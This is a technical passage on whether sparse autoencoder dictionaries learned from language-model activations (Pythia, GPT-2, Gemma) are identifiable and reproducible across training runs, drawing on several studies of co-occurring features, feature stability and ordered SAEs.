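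The pursuit columns test conditioning more directly. The AbsTopK dictionaries from two runs on Pythia have an average similarity of 0.873, and their encoders share about 31 of 40 active atoms. When matching pursuit selects the atoms, the runs share only about 23. If the dictionaries were well conditioned enough to determine the coefficients, the runs should share at least as many atoms with pursuit as with the encoders. The overlap penalty raises the pursuit count to about 26, which suggests that conditioning is part of the problem.

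### Do the features come apart?

Dorrell tested the pairwise condition for optimal dictionaries on an SAE trained on the activations of GPT-2 small. This condition requires one feature to be strong enough in some samples where the other is inactive. Dorrell found no violations among about 3,700 features, or about 14 million ordered pairs, and none in the sampled sets of up to 100 features.

This result concerns the learned features, so it doesn't show that the true features can occur without one another. Every dictionary at a local minimum of the objective has to pass the test, however the true features co-occur. For example, if "dog" never occurs without "animal", the SAE can still pass by making the two atoms mutually exclusive. The richness condition of Nelson and colleagues has the same limitation because it applies to the SAE's own coefficients.

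Some concepts can't occur without others. For example, every occurrence of the word "short" is also an occurrence of a word that starts with S. If a model has a feature for each, as the spelling experiments on Gemma-2-2B suggest, the feature for "short" fails the singleton intersection property no matter how much text is sampled.

In other cases the choice of text matters. Dorrell also applied the SAE, which was trained on English web pages, to other text. English Wikipedia produced no violations, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did. For example, one feature responded to French loan words in English text, but in French text it was active so widely that a grammatical feature for words like "as" never occurred without it. Conversely, it should be possible for two features to always occur together in one corpus but separately in another. A more varied corpus could then make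 more features identifiable, while a larger sample of the same text could not.

### Are there enough samples, and are the features linear?

Nelson and colleagues trained each Pythia SAE on 512 million activations. That is far more than the 167,936 samples that were enough for a ring of 4,096 sources, and far fewer than the 5 × 10¹⁰¹ in the worst-case theorem. The figure for the ring assumes that the same supports recur. If each support needs 41 samples, 512 million samples can cover at most 12.5 million supports. Nelson and colleagues don't report how often a support recurs, and their theorem doesn't address this because it assumes unlimited data.

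The sample counts are more favorable for a single pair of features. An average atom is active in about five million of the 512 million samples. Even if another feature were active in 99.99% of those, about 500 samples would contain the first without the second. But a feature that occurs once in a million samples would appear only about 500 times. If another feature were active in 99% of those, about five samples would distinguish the two, and the residuals on Pythia are large enough to obscure those five.

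It's also unclear whether the features are linear directions, given the conflicting findings about weekdays. Nelson and colleagues treat activations as points on a curved surface, without assuming that they are sums of true features. An SAE approximates this surface with flat patches, one for each support. Two SAEs can then learn the same patches even if their atoms don't correspond to anything the network uses.

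To meet the density requirement, the data in each of these patches must vary in all k dimensions. Exceptions may be fairly common, although Nelson and colleagues regard them as pathological. TopK uses 40 atoms for nearly every sample, even in regions where the activations vary in fewer than 40 dimensions. In such regions the data may not determine which 40 atoms to use.

### Do separate runs find the same features?

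Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that SAEs trained on the same model and data with different random seeds can learn substantially different features. Song and colleagues (2025), however, argued that the dictionaries of TopK SAEs are fairly stable. The two findings are partly compatible, because when the average similarity is about 0.8, as in the table for real activations, many atoms can be nearly identical while a substantial minority have no close match.

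*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, supports this picture. The researchers trained 96 TopK SAEs on the activations of GPT-2, each with 16,384 atoms, 64 of them active at a time. They counted an atom as reappearing in another run if that run had an atom with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, an atom reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many atoms reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few were in between.

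The stable atoms also contributed more to the reconstruction. Removing unstable atoms barely worsened it, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable atoms as stable ones to compensate for the unstable atoms' lower frequency. Automatically generated descriptions were more often about word fragments for unstable atoms and more often about phrases for stable ones.

Gerasimov and colleagues propose that the instability arises because different runs produce different axes within the same subspace. They found that the unstable atoms in one run spanned nearly the same subspace as those in another. They also built synthetic data in which SAEs recovered the subspace of a group of features but not the individual features. A shortage of samples probably doesn't explain the instability. Unstable atoms were active in 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable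 ones, so a million tokens would still contain about 1,800 examples.

The theory predicts this for sources that always occur together, where the data determine their span but not the individual atoms. But it predicts many small subspaces, one for each inseparable group, and the unstable atoms' subspace had an effective dimension of about 60% of the dimensions available. A single large subspace is much weaker evidence of inseparable groups, since it could also contain atoms that vary between runs for other reasons.

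Song and colleagues also gave a theoretical argument for stability. They showed that a TopK SAE with exact sparsity and zero error has a dictionary with a spark above 2k, according to *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025). No SAE on real activations has zero error. Even if one did, a spark above 2k would only make the coefficients unique for that dictionary. Whether the dictionary itself is unique also depends on which features occur together.

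Wang and colleagues tried to make results more consistent across runs by putting the atoms in a fixed order. Their ordered SAE extends the Matryoshka design. It averages the reconstruction error over every cut-off (the first atom alone, the first two, and so on), which favors placing the most useful atoms first. They tested it on synthetic data with 80 dimensions and 100 atoms, five of which were active at a time.

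| SAE | Similarity between runs | Similarity to the true atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Matryoshka, fixed groups | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Matryoshka, random groups | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Ordered | 0.66 | 0.81 |

The standard SAEs were more similar to each other than to the true dictionary, so some of the atoms they agreed on were wrong. The ordered SAE did much better in this test. But in another synthetic test, with 32 atoms in 16 dimensions, standard TopK and Matryoshka SAEs also reached a similarity of about 0.9 to the true atoms when all features were about equally common.

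On Gemma-2-2B, the first atoms of the ordered SAEs were more stable than those of Matryoshka SAEs, but the later atoms and the dictionary as a whole were less stable.

Two SAEs can also agree because they started from the same values. Wang and colleagues trained pairs of ordered SAEs on Pythia-70M, a still smaller model, using a different text dataset for each SAE in a pair. When both SAEs started from the same random values, their average similarity was 0.8. Wang and colleagues suspect this is partly because the later atoms hardly moved during training.

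### How much of the dictionary could be right?

The case that the conditions roughly hold is strongest for the stable atoms. Most atoms in the GPT-2 study reappear in most runs, and they account for most of the reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues also collected atoms from several runs, built a new dictionary from the most stable ones and trained it briefly. It reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary SAE. If the data didn't determine these atoms at all, so many independent runs probably wouldn't find them. The theory also allows some atoms to be identifiable when others aren't.

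However, a sparsity objective can favour the same wrong atom in every run, such as one that merges "dog" with "animal". The matching rule could also hide differences between runs. If two perpendicular features are equally strong, their merged atom has a cosine similarity of 0.707 with each, just above the threshold of 0.7. A run that merged the features would then count as agreeing with one that kept them apart.

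Plascencia's experiments don't use real activations, but they show that similar losses across runs are weak evidence that the runs found the right dictionary. In each setting, all 20 runs ended with losses that agreed to three decimal places, and none recovered the dictionary. The experiments also show that the effect of co-occurrence is hard to isolate. Making one feature depend on another also reduced its frequency from one in 32 samples to one in 1,024, so the experiment couldn't separate the effect of dependence from the effect of rarity.

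Wang and colleagues suggest a more demanding test, comparing runs trained on different collections of text. When the random seeds also differed, similarity was about 0.1 to 0.2 lower than between runs on the same text. Atoms that recur across corpora are less likely to depend on which features happen to occur together in one corpus. But the test can't detect a merger of features that occur together in all text, like "short" and "starts with S". To detect such a merger, we need evidence from outside the activations, such as labels for when each feature is present.
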